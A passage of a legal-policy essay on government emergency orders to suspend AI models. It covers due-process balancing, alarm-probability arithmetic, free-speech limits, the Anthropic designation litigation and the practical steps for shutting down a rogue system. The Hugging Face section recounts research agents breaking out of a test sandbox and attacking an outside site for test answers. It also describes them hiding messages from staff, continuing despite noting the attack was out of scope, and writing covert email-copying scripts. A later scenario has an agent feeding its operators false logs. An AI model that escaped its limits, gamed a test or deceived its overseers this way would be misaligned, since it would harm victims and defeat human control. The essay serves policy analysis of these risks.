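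The Court remarked that stopping the whole business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company's lawyer had not pressed the point. An official who suspects one AI model would similarly have a weak case for shutting down everything its developer sells. The company also complained that destroying the poultry would destroy the evidence it needed for the later lawsuit. An AI order avoids this problem if it leaves the model's weights intact.

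The government can sometimes act before a hearing even when the danger is not deadly. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950), regulators had seized a vitamin product eleven times in four months because they had probable cause to believe its labels misled buyers, though they did not claim that it harmed anyone. The Court upheld the power because a hearing at some stage is enough when only property is at stake. However, each seizure came with a court case in which the company could get a full hearing. The letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June started no such case, so Anthropic would have had to bring one itself.

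The closest precedent for an AI shutdown order is probably the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981). Congress had required federal officials to stop a surface mine immediately if a violation put the public in imminent danger. It had in mind disasters such as the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, in which a coal-waste dam collapsed and killed 124 people. The law treated a danger as imminent if a rational person would not stay exposed to it for as long as the repair would take. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the site.

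A lower court had blocked these orders, partly because inspectors had issued three against one company that later won its appeals. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the company's successful appeals showed the review procedure worked. It added that "a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action" might lead to a different result, but that three mistakes did not establish such a pattern.

### The balancing test

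To decide how much procedure a particular order needs, courts use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. Officials stopped them in 1972 after reading his doctors' reports, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
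2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

If officials suspend a model that earns $20 million a day, the first factor favours the developer more than it favoured Eldridge. Eldridge would have received all his missed payments if he had won, but a developer usually recovers nothing, even if the order was unlawful. The Court also said that it matters how long a wrongful loss could last. A mistaken suspension costs this developer $60 million in revenue over three days and $2 billion over 100 days.

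The risk of error is also higher. Disability decisions mostly relied on routine medical reports, which the Court considered trustworthy. It was not much troubled by the share of decisions that officials later reversed, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on how one counted. AI has no comparable routine report, and experts can disagree about what a test result means, as Anthropic and the government did in June. A call to the developer's engineers might reveal within an hour that an alarming log came from a simulated network. Because the call takes so little time, a court might well expect officials to make it unless an attack was already under way.

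On the third factor, the government could not rely much on expense. Hearings on demand would have been costly for the disability programme, which paid about 3.7 million people, but orders against AI models would be rare. The government's main argument would be the harm a model could do while the two sides prepared for a hearing.

A suspension of a few days would very probably satisfy due process if a proper hearing followed promptly. The government's position would weaken as losses from the suspension grew. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would be easier to challenge than the mining orders in *Hodel*, because the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

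### A worked decision

Due process requires a fair procedure but does not tell an official how probable a danger must be. Some simple arithmetic with invented numbers gives a starting point. Suppose an order costs $2 billion and, if the danger is real, has a 50% chance of averting $100 billion of harm. The order is worth issuing if the probability of danger is higher than:

cost ÷ (chance of averting the harm × size of the harm) = 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 4%

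After an alarm, an official has to work out how likely it is that the danger is real. Suppose monitors examine 4,000 suspicious cases, of which 1 in 200 is dangerous. That makes 20 dangerous cases and 3,980 harmless ones. If the monitors detect 90% of the dangerous cases, they raise 18 correct alarms. If they also raise an alarm in 5% of the harmless cases, they raise 199 false ones. Only 18 of the 217 alarms are correct, so the probability that a given alarm signals a real danger is about 8%.

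That is twice the 4% threshold, so the order is justified even though about 11 in 12 such orders would stop a harmless model. Twelve orders would cost $24 billion, and on average one of them would target a real danger and avert an expected $50 billion of harm.

A law requiring officials to show that danger was more likely than not would therefore prohibit orders worth issuing. The 1908 rule would also work badly, because officials who had to prove to a jury that the danger was real would lose about 11 cases in 12. A reviewer should instead ask whether the order was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, and then whether current evidence justifies continuing it.

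The high error rate also makes careless officials hard to identify. Even if officials' 8% estimate were correct, ten orders in a row would all turn out to be mistaken about 42% of the time. Since orders would be rare, a court might wait many years for a record long enough to show the pattern of abuse that *Hodel* mentions.

The best way to reduce the cost of mistakes is to make the first order short. In this example, a 100-day suspension costs $2 billion. Officials could instead suspend each model for three days and extend the order to 100 days only if testers confirmed the danger. The table is based on the assumption that the testers recognise 90% of the dangerous models and clear 90% of the harmless ones.

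| | 100-day order after every alarm | Three-day order, extended if tests confirm the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Long suspensions | 217 | About 36 |
| Share of long suspensions that are mistaken | 92% | 55% |
| Total cost | $434 billion | About $83 billion |
| Expected harm averted | $900 billion | $810 billion |

A quick review cuts the cost by about four-fifths and gives up a tenth of the benefit. But it needs testers who already have access to the model. A 90% detection rate would also be far too optimistic for a model that behaves well only during tests.

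### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows what share of suspicious cases are real. If it were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 200, an alarm would mean only a 0.9% chance of real danger, and the $2 billion order would not be worthwhile. The order is worthwhile only if the share is above about 1 in 430, and there is too little experience with dangerous AI systems to tell whether it is.

The other inputs are just as uncertain. If rivals sell similar models, an order might have only a 5% chance of preventing the harm, which raises the threshold from 4% to 40%. If an official imagines a harm of $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.04%. This last problem is the most serious, because officials could justify almost any order by describing a large enough disaster. Public fear might encourage them to do this. Frazier notes that, after the summer's incidents, half of American adults thought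 AI development should be paused.

The calculation also ignores the incentive that suspensions give developers to report less, which would lower the 90% detection rate.

An official who refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide whether to act, and the guess behind that decision is then hidden. Written estimates let a reviewer see which assumption the order depends on and ask the developer to challenge it. Wasil and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for plausible threats without waiting for certainty. This is right for plans and drills, which do little harm if the threat never appears, but plausibility alone is too weak a reason to suspend a product that millions of people use.

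Officials could instead state a range for each number and issue shorter orders when the ranges are wider. A three-day suspension that costs $60 million and has only a 5% chance of averting a $100 billion harm would be worthwhile if the danger had more than a 1.2% chance of being real. It would not be worthwhile if only 1 in 2,000 such dangers were real, so even a short order needs some specific evidence.

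### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of whether officials could get such evidence in time. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an environment without direct internet access, where the agents could install software only through an internal package store called Artifactory. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents broke out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

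In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed the earlier events from a talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI's August technical report gives most of the later dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet indirectly, by making Artifactory fetch outside content |
| 4–6 July | Agents' takeover of Artifactory causes an outage; OpenAI patches the flaw and deletes the messages they had left for each other |
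| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents, without knowing whose they are |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate an intrusion into its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models involved |

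No official could have stopped the attack once it had begun. The agents went from controlling one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrative access across several computer clusters in under 13 hours. Even after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, an official would not have known which company to send an order to. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

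By 20 July OpenAI was already containing the agents, so an order could have added only outside checks. Those checks might have been useful, because OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using the family of research models, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

The best opportunity came earlier in the month. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes the takeover of 4–6 July as a separate security incident, similar to the later one. Officials would have known about it by about 8 July, three days before the attack, if OpenAI had been required to report it within 48 hours, as California's panel proposes. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days, so under that rule they might not have heard until 21 July, the day of OpenAI's public announcement. The public learned of the takeover on 5 August.

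A report alone might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI had patched the flaw and apparently nobody outside the company had suffered serious harm, so an official might reasonably have considered the matter closed. He would have had to pause the hacking tests until an outside inspector confirmed that the agents could not reach the internet. This would have cost little, because it would not have interrupted any service to customers. A week's pause that cost $10 million and had an even chance of averting $1 billion in harm would have been worthwhile if the probability of that harm without a pause was above 2%. It probably was, since the agents had just taken over an internal system. But the official would have needed a prompt report, legal power over internal tests and inspectors able to check the repair.

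### What should trigger an order

A trigger based on harm already done is the easiest to verify and the hardest to abuse, but it comes too late to prevent the first disaster. It might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. OpenAI says the agents also stole passwords and read private source code, but none of this obviously amounts to the deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage that most of the American proposals require.

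A trigger based on dangerous capability would let the state act much earlier. OpenAI was running the test to find out how well its models could hack, so it had good reason to treat them as potentially dangerous. But this trigger covers too much. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also available commercially with stronger safeguards, and the ability to find security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. A capability finding is a good reason to require secure test environments and regular inspections, but a weak reason to suspend a model unless its safeguards have also failed.

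Agents' behaviour gave the most useful warning in this case. By 26 May agents had gained internet access that the test was designed to deny them, and by early July they had taken over an internal system. But strange behaviour often has an innocent cause. Agents began leaving each other messages partly because staff had forgotten to upload a file that one of them needed. A workable rule would therefore cover serious breaches of the operator's limits, such as using stolen passwords or reaching a forbidden network, even during a test.

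The agents' recorded reasoning would have helped to separate serious cases from innocent ones. SC Media quotes one agent as noting that an attack on outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope" before deciding to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. An official who had seen that record in early July would have had strong grounds for a short-term order, but only OpenAI had such records.

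### Who supplies the evidence

When the developer holds most of the evidence, it can also influence what investigators examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7–13 July. Their 91-page report was a serious outside check, but the period excluded the first internet access in May and the takeover in early July, which matter most for deciding whether somebody should have acted sooner.

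A developer's first account may also be incomplete even when the developer does not intend to mislead. On 21 July OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it said that this was a research prototype never intended for the public, and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to break into Hugging Face. An official who relied on the first statement might have blocked the wrong model. According to the news site The Record, OpenAI also did not say at first what data the agents had accessed or how long they had been inside.

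Victims are the best independent source, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew they were responsible. But The Record reports that when Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models' safety filters blocked part of the work, so the company switched to open-source models. Government investigators would need suitable tools ready before an emergency.

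Employees can warn officials earlier than victims can. Wasil and colleagues propose regular government interviews with employees at frontier developers, and a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, worried employees do not know whom to call or whether anyone will take them seriously. A single employee may misunderstand an incident or hold a grudge, so officials should normally follow up a call with an inspection before issuing an order.

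The law could also divide the burden of proof. To issue a three-day order, officials would need specific evidence, such as a victim's records or an inspector's finding. The developer would then have to hand over its complete logs, and if it refused, the reviewer could assume the logs supported the government's case. Developers might respond by keeping fewer logs, so the law would have to specify which records they must keep and for how long.

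## Free speech and selective use of the power

Officials with good evidence that a model is dangerous may still lose in court if their order violates the First Amendment, which bars the US government from restricting free speech. A developer could argue that the order restricts speech, because a model consists of code and produces words, or that officials targeted the developer for something it had said. Anthropic has made the second argument in court since March 2026, with mixed results.

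### Is a model speech?

The first argument runs in four steps:

1. Computer code can be speech.
2. Model weights are code, or at least information.
3. A running model produces speech.
4. An order against publishing the weights or running the model therefore restricts speech, and the government must justify it under a demanding test.

Courts have largely accepted that source code, the form of a program that people can read, can count as speech. In the 1990s, the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, but the government relaxed its rules before the full court reached a decision.

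A different appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing such code but required a licence for an electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it told judges to consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

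The second step is more doubtful. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, because nobody debates trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers instruct a machine, not a person. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on object code, though Mark and Scher write that it refused to protect it. A developer could also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech. Researchers publish weights so that others can study them, which makes an open release look more like communication than a private file does.

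The third step depends on who is using the model and for what. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, as they would text produced with any other tool, but not to give the model rights of its own. The few rulings so far fit this view. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked a California law on election deepfakes in a suit brought by a man who had imitated Kamala Harris's voice in a parody video. In May 2025 another judge, hearing a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide, was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but let the developer, Character Technologies, rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled.

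An agent's actions are easier to classify. A command that empties a bank account consists of text, but so does a bank robber's note.

Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't always follow. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that customers were using for prostitution. The Court saw no free-speech problem because the state was acting against the prostitution and would have closed any other shop for the same reason. An order stopping an AI agent that is breaking into hospital networks should be equally easy to defend.

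### The TikTok ruling

The Supreme Court's most relevant recent decision is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), which upheld the 2024 law banning the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. About 170 million Americans used the app. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

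The Court upheld the TikTok law because Congress had acted mainly to stop China from collecting Americans' data, regardless of the opinions on the app. The Court did not require proof that China had already taken data through TikTok, only that Congress had reasonably inferred that it might. A government restricting an AI model before any disaster could use the same reasoning.

But the Court called its ruling narrow. Congress had studied TikTok for years and written a specific statute, whereas one official would usually issue an AI emergency order within days. The danger also came from a foreign adversary's control of TikTok, so the same app could have kept running under a new owner. Suspending an American developer's model removes the service entirely. The government would still have a good case if the order was short-lived and based on what the model can do, but it could not count on as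 much deference from the courts.

The likely result depends on what officials want to stop.

| Order | Speech affected | Likely treatment in court |
|---|---|---|
| Do not publish this research | The researcher's own words | Almost always unconstitutional |
| Do not release these weights | Disputed | Probably intermediate scrutiny; lawful with good evidence of a dangerous ability |
| Suspend this service | Users' reading and writing | Intermediate scrutiny, or none if the order targets conduct such as hacking |
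| Halt this training run | Little, since the model has not yet produced anything for the public | Free speech is a weak objection |

A developer could answer the argument in the last row by comparing chips to a printer's ink. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. However, Minnesota had singled out the press, while a limit on dangerous training runs would apply whatever the model was meant to say. The developer's argument would be much stronger if officials halted only the runs of companies whose chatbots they considered politically biased.

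### Prior restraint and secret research

An order against publication is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The Supreme Court has treated prior restraints as presumptively unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), though it suggested an exception for wartime secrets such as the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and lawyers have used his phrase as a test ever since.

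The government convinced a trial judge that it had met that test in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, based on public sources and interviews, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he barred publication in March because he thought it might help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so the government dropped the case before any appeals court ruled on the ban. The magazine ran the article that autumn.

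Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats such information as secret "restricted data" even if a private citizen worked it out alone, and lets the government ask a court to stop its disclosure. No similar law covers AI, and the Act is a less certain precedent than its long history suggests. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors have seldom used it against leaks, partly because a trial might expose more secrets. For example, prosecutors used espionage law in 2008 to charge Ben-Ami Kadish with passing documents to Israel, some of them about nuclear weapons.

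The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is less well known but affects many more people. If publishing a patent application might harm national security, a defence agency can have the Patent Office order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Orders last up to a year, but agencies can renew them, and about 6,000 are in force. Inventors can claim compensation. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order for an encryption device, which the government withdrew after protests. AI companies can avoid the Act by not applying for patents, and most keep their methods as trade secrets anyway, so the Act gives officials little control over frontier research.

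### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher consider two wider systems, licensing and classification. Under licensing, a developer would need regulators' approval before training a model, publishing its weights or offering it to customers. Under classification, the government would classify dangerous AI research, as it does nuclear research. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept licensing even if models count as speech, but to treat classification as a classic prior restraint. It would then survive only if the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

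The distinction is sound, but licensing is harder to defend than they suggest. They argue that an approval procedure contains enough safeguards for an aggrieved developer, but that depends on how Congress writes it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short fixed period, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. The *Bernstein* panel rejected the encryption rules partly because they had no firm time limit and no meaningful court review. An AI licensing office that took a year to test a model would invite the same objection. Courts are more lenient with permit systems that don't depend on the content of speech, which might include a licence based on a model's hacking ability but would not include one based on the opinions it expresses.

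Their standard would also rule out most of a classification system. Someone who reads a paper on cheaper training still needs chips, data and months of work to build anything dangerous, so the government could seldom call the threat immediate. It would have a better case against a page of instructions for getting around a public model's safeguards, because attackers could use the instructions the same day. Officials could seek an injunction, but the information might soon appear elsewhere, as it did in the *Progressive* case.

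Scientists can also voluntarily withhold results, which raises no First Amendment question. Mark and Scher write that in 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. AI laboratories could agree to do the same as the American physicists, but this would work only while every group with the result cooperated.

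### The designation of Anthropic

The First Amendment also limits why officials may use a power they lawfully hold. The main AI case arose from the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused the demand in a public statement on 26 February 2026.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and called the company "radical left" and "woke". About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he formalized the designation under two procurement statutes, which let officials exclude a risky supplier from sensitive government systems.

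The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the government's reasons, nearly all of which came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that its restrictions amounted to an operational veto, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

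Anthropic sued on 9 March, claiming that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show three things:

- it had engaged in protected speech;
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak;
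- the speech was a substantial motive for that response.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Lin found that it could not, because it had accepted the restrictions for two years, given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The government's technical case had also failed, because undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the department had deployed it. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

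Lin also found a violation of due process, because nothing was urgent enough to justify acting before Anthropic could respond. She left the department free to choose another supplier, and she rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

#### The appeals court in Washington

The second statute required Anthropic to bring its other challenge directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which took a different view and refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military procurement during a conflict. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that they admitted they found it difficult to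 decide what counts as urgent enough to shorten the normal procedure.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had shown it could enforce its restrictions by training them into a model, so the department reasonably feared that a defence system might "fail to engage". He concluded that the company had lost the work because it refused an essential contract term, not because it campaigned for AI safety, and that prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards satisfied due process.

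In the majority's reading, a supplier with no bad intent can be a risk under this statute merely because it might limit a function the government considers necessary, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied on past refusals by Claude, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

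On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The Washington designation remains in force, so defence contractors still cannot use Claude in work the designation covers.

The two rulings conflict only in part. They concern different statutes and measures of different breadth, but on retaliation and due process the judges reached opposite conclusions about much the same events. Katsas's reasoning is fairly persuasive when applied to a customer that doesn't want a product with restrictions, but it can't justify the boycott of Anthropic by unrelated businesses.

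A shutdown order would look more like the measures Lin condemned, because the government would be acting as a regulator instead of a customer. A developer could use the three-part test, and the government would win if it could prove that it would have stopped the model anyway. That would be easy to prove if the model were attacking a power grid. When the evidence is weaker, the government may lose a case it would otherwise have won because an official insulted the company in public.

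Courts will probably keep reviewing such orders. Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm representing 149 former judges in the Washington case, argued that ordinary judicial review has no exception for national security. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin's decision for underrating the military's need for reliable suppliers, but he agreed with her that officials cannot end a court's review by invoking national security. The main disagreement is about how much judges should defer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description fits every frontier model, so if unpredictability alone justified an order, officials could target any developer they disliked.

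A developer that officials singled out could also claim a denial of equal protection, but it would have to show that they had no rational basis for treating it differently from a similar company, and officials can nearly always offer one. Favouritism is even harder to challenge, because a company seldom has standing to sue over the government's failure to enforce a law against a rival. Trump, for example, repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok law after the Supreme Court had upheld it.

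### Safeguards against targeting

Four safeguards would make an emergency power harder to misuse. Each costs some secrecy or speed.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Cost in secrecy | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Orders based on a grudge, and reasons that change later | Attackers may learn of a weakness | Hours |
| Equal criteria | Stopping a critic while an equally dangerous rival stays online | Developers may learn how to pass the tests | Days, to test rival models |
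| Expiry | A temporary order that becomes a permanent punishment | Almost none | None at first; officials must prepare each renewal |
| Independent review | Officials judging their own case | Reviewers must see classified evidence | None if review follows the order; days or more if it comes first |

Officials can publish their reasons for using the power and still withhold dangerous details. If users have found a way around a model's safeguards, officials could name the model and the type of danger within a day, and give the instructions for bypassing the safeguards only to the developer and the reviewer. Anthropic had to sue before it learned the factual basis for its designation. Secrecy was not the obstacle, since the government eventually put its entire record on the public court docket.

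Applying the same criteria to every developer is the most direct protection against singling one out, but also the slowest. Officials could first issue a short-term order, then run the same tests on the closest rival models before extending it. If a rival did equally badly, officials would have to restrict it too or explain the difference, for example by showing that the rival monitors its users more closely. They would need access to both models. They might keep the exact test questions secret so that developers could not train for them.

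Putting an expiry date on emergency orders adds little burden. Both orders of 27 February were meant to be permanent, apart from a transition of up to six months. If they had lapsed after 14 days, Hegseth would have had to produce evidence to renew them, instead of leaving Anthropic to find a court that would intervene.

Speed matters most in court review. Lin's injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the Washington court took 200 days to decide. A developer losing $20 million a day would have lost $340 million by the first ruling and $4 billion by the second. American surveillance law provides a faster procedure. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve wiretapping a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court normally hears only the government's side. A similar court for AI orders should also hear the developer, through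 lawyers with security clearance if necessary.

The law could also bar anyone negotiating with a company from assessing the danger it poses. That would take almost no extra time if the agency had named a different assessor in advance. The Pentagon's regulations for the designation that Lin struck down assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence office, but Michael wrote it instead.

That statute contained other sensible safeguards. Hegseth had to find in writing that no milder measure would work, and explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He sent six identical notices that asserted the conclusion and discussed no alternatives, and the designation took effect anyway. Congress could prevent this in an AI law by having an order lapse if the required explanation is missing. Since a clerical mistake should not put a dangerous model back online, officials could have one day to correct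 the omission.

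## Whether a shutdown order can be carried out

A shutdown order that survives every legal challenge can still fail if nobody finds the right machines and stops them before the system does more harm. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, an October 2026 Brown University paper by Colgan and colleagues, describes six steps that people could take against a system that has escaped its operator's control, from monitoring to cutting the electricity. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly.

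They focus on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the law. If it could move to new computers faster than anyone could detect it, cutting the power would probably achieve nothing.

Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from a 2025 RAND report by Elika Somani and colleagues on preparing for such incidents. The definition depends on whether human oversight fails to "adequately constrain" a system. People can disagree about what is adequate, so they may spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about whether it is one. Colgan and colleagues give this disagreement as one of four reasons why officials might have to resort to cutting the power. The others are that the developer refuses to act, that it cannot act, and that the system has turned the developer's own passwords and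 monitoring against it.

These failures could easily happen together, because a capable system might cause several at once, for instance by feeding its operators false records. If each of the first five steps had an independent 20% chance of failing, all five would fail in about one in 3,000 emergencies. The real risk could be far higher because the failures may not be independent.

| Step | Who must act | Authority today | What commonly fails |
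|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | The developer, or the customer running the system | Their own policies | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Revoking passwords and disconnecting the system voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | Their control of accounts, and their contracts | The system has access that nobody knows about |
| 3. Switching off the model | The developer | Its own decision, perhaps under threat of an export-control letter | Copies are running on other people's machines |
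| 4. Shutting down the facility | The data centre's operator | Its contract with the customer, or a court order | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Forcing a network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges and the data centre | A court order, or untested emergency powers | One connection stays open |
| 6. Cutting grid power | The utility, the grid operator and the government | The utility's service rules, or a court order | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

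### The developer's own controls

Companies can take the first three steps without a government order, but only if somebody notices the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring system ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The system caught eight of the attacks in every run and missed half of the 40 in every run. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI overhauled its response system after that attack, and the next attack may look different.

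Some warnings come before any damage. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, but had never run them. OpenAI suspected that its training methods were responsible. An official would have struggled to justify a shutdown on that evidence, though revoking the agent's access to email would have been reasonable.

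Revoking access is more precise than switching off a model. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a tool that can stop a single request, one agent or a company's entire account. The tool also blocks the passwords the agent needs, but it can't block a password that nobody knows the agent has. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert advises firms to list all their agents and give each workload its own identity. An operator could then cut off one agent and leave the rest working.

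Switching off the model is the most effective of the three when the developer runs it on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June. It is less reliable if the system has taken over some of those computers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that OpenAI's escaped agents had taken control of a large part of the company's infrastructure. An off switch on the same infrastructure might not work, so developers should keep it on separate machines.

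### The data centre and the network

Colgan and colleagues give an example in which the developer cannot help. A mid-sized firm runs an adapted hacking model as an agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm believes nothing is wrong.

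The data centre's operator could unplug the firm's machines in minutes if it knew which ones they were. But it cannot see what the software is doing, and the firm would sincerely deny the accusation. Cutting the firm off might also breach its contract. A cautious operator would wait for a court order, which Colgan and colleagues consider the most realistic way to force a shutdown, though a slow one.

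Courts have helped the government stop harmful software. In 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let officials replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send those computers a command to stop the malware. In 2021 a judge in Texas let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of mail servers without telling the owners first. In both cases investigators already knew which machines to target. With a rogue agent, finding the machines might take longer than getting a court order.

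The law also leaves a gap when an AI agent hacks without anyone intending it. A search warrant normally requires evidence of a crime, and hacking is a crime only if somebody does it intentionally, so a firm deceived by its own agent may have committed none. Investigators could not yet rule out a human culprit, so a judge would probably still let them examine the machines, but might hesitate to keep the machines off for long.

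If the operator won't act, officials could turn to the companies that carry its internet traffic, but the operator may get back online through another company. In 2008, two network companies cut off McColo, a Californian web host whose customers sent much of the world's spam, and spam worldwide fell by more than half. A few days later McColo briefly reconnected through a third company, and spammers used the time to move control of infected computers to Russia.

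Delay matters because a system, or the person using it, might copy the model elsewhere. Copying a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes. Officials should therefore probably ask first for a strict limit on outgoing data. A data centre can impose one without switching anything off, so a mistaken request would do less harm than a mistaken shutdown order.

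### Cutting the power

Engineers design data centres to survive power cuts. Batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon afterwards, often with enough fuel for at least a day. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia, home to the world's densest cluster of data centres, has had at least three such events since 2024:

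- **July 2024.** A voltage fluctuation made 60 data centres disconnect at once, which left the grid with 1,500 megawatts more than it needed, according to the Belfer Center. They switched to on-site generators, and the grid operator had to scale back power plants to avoid cascading outages, as Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025) reports.
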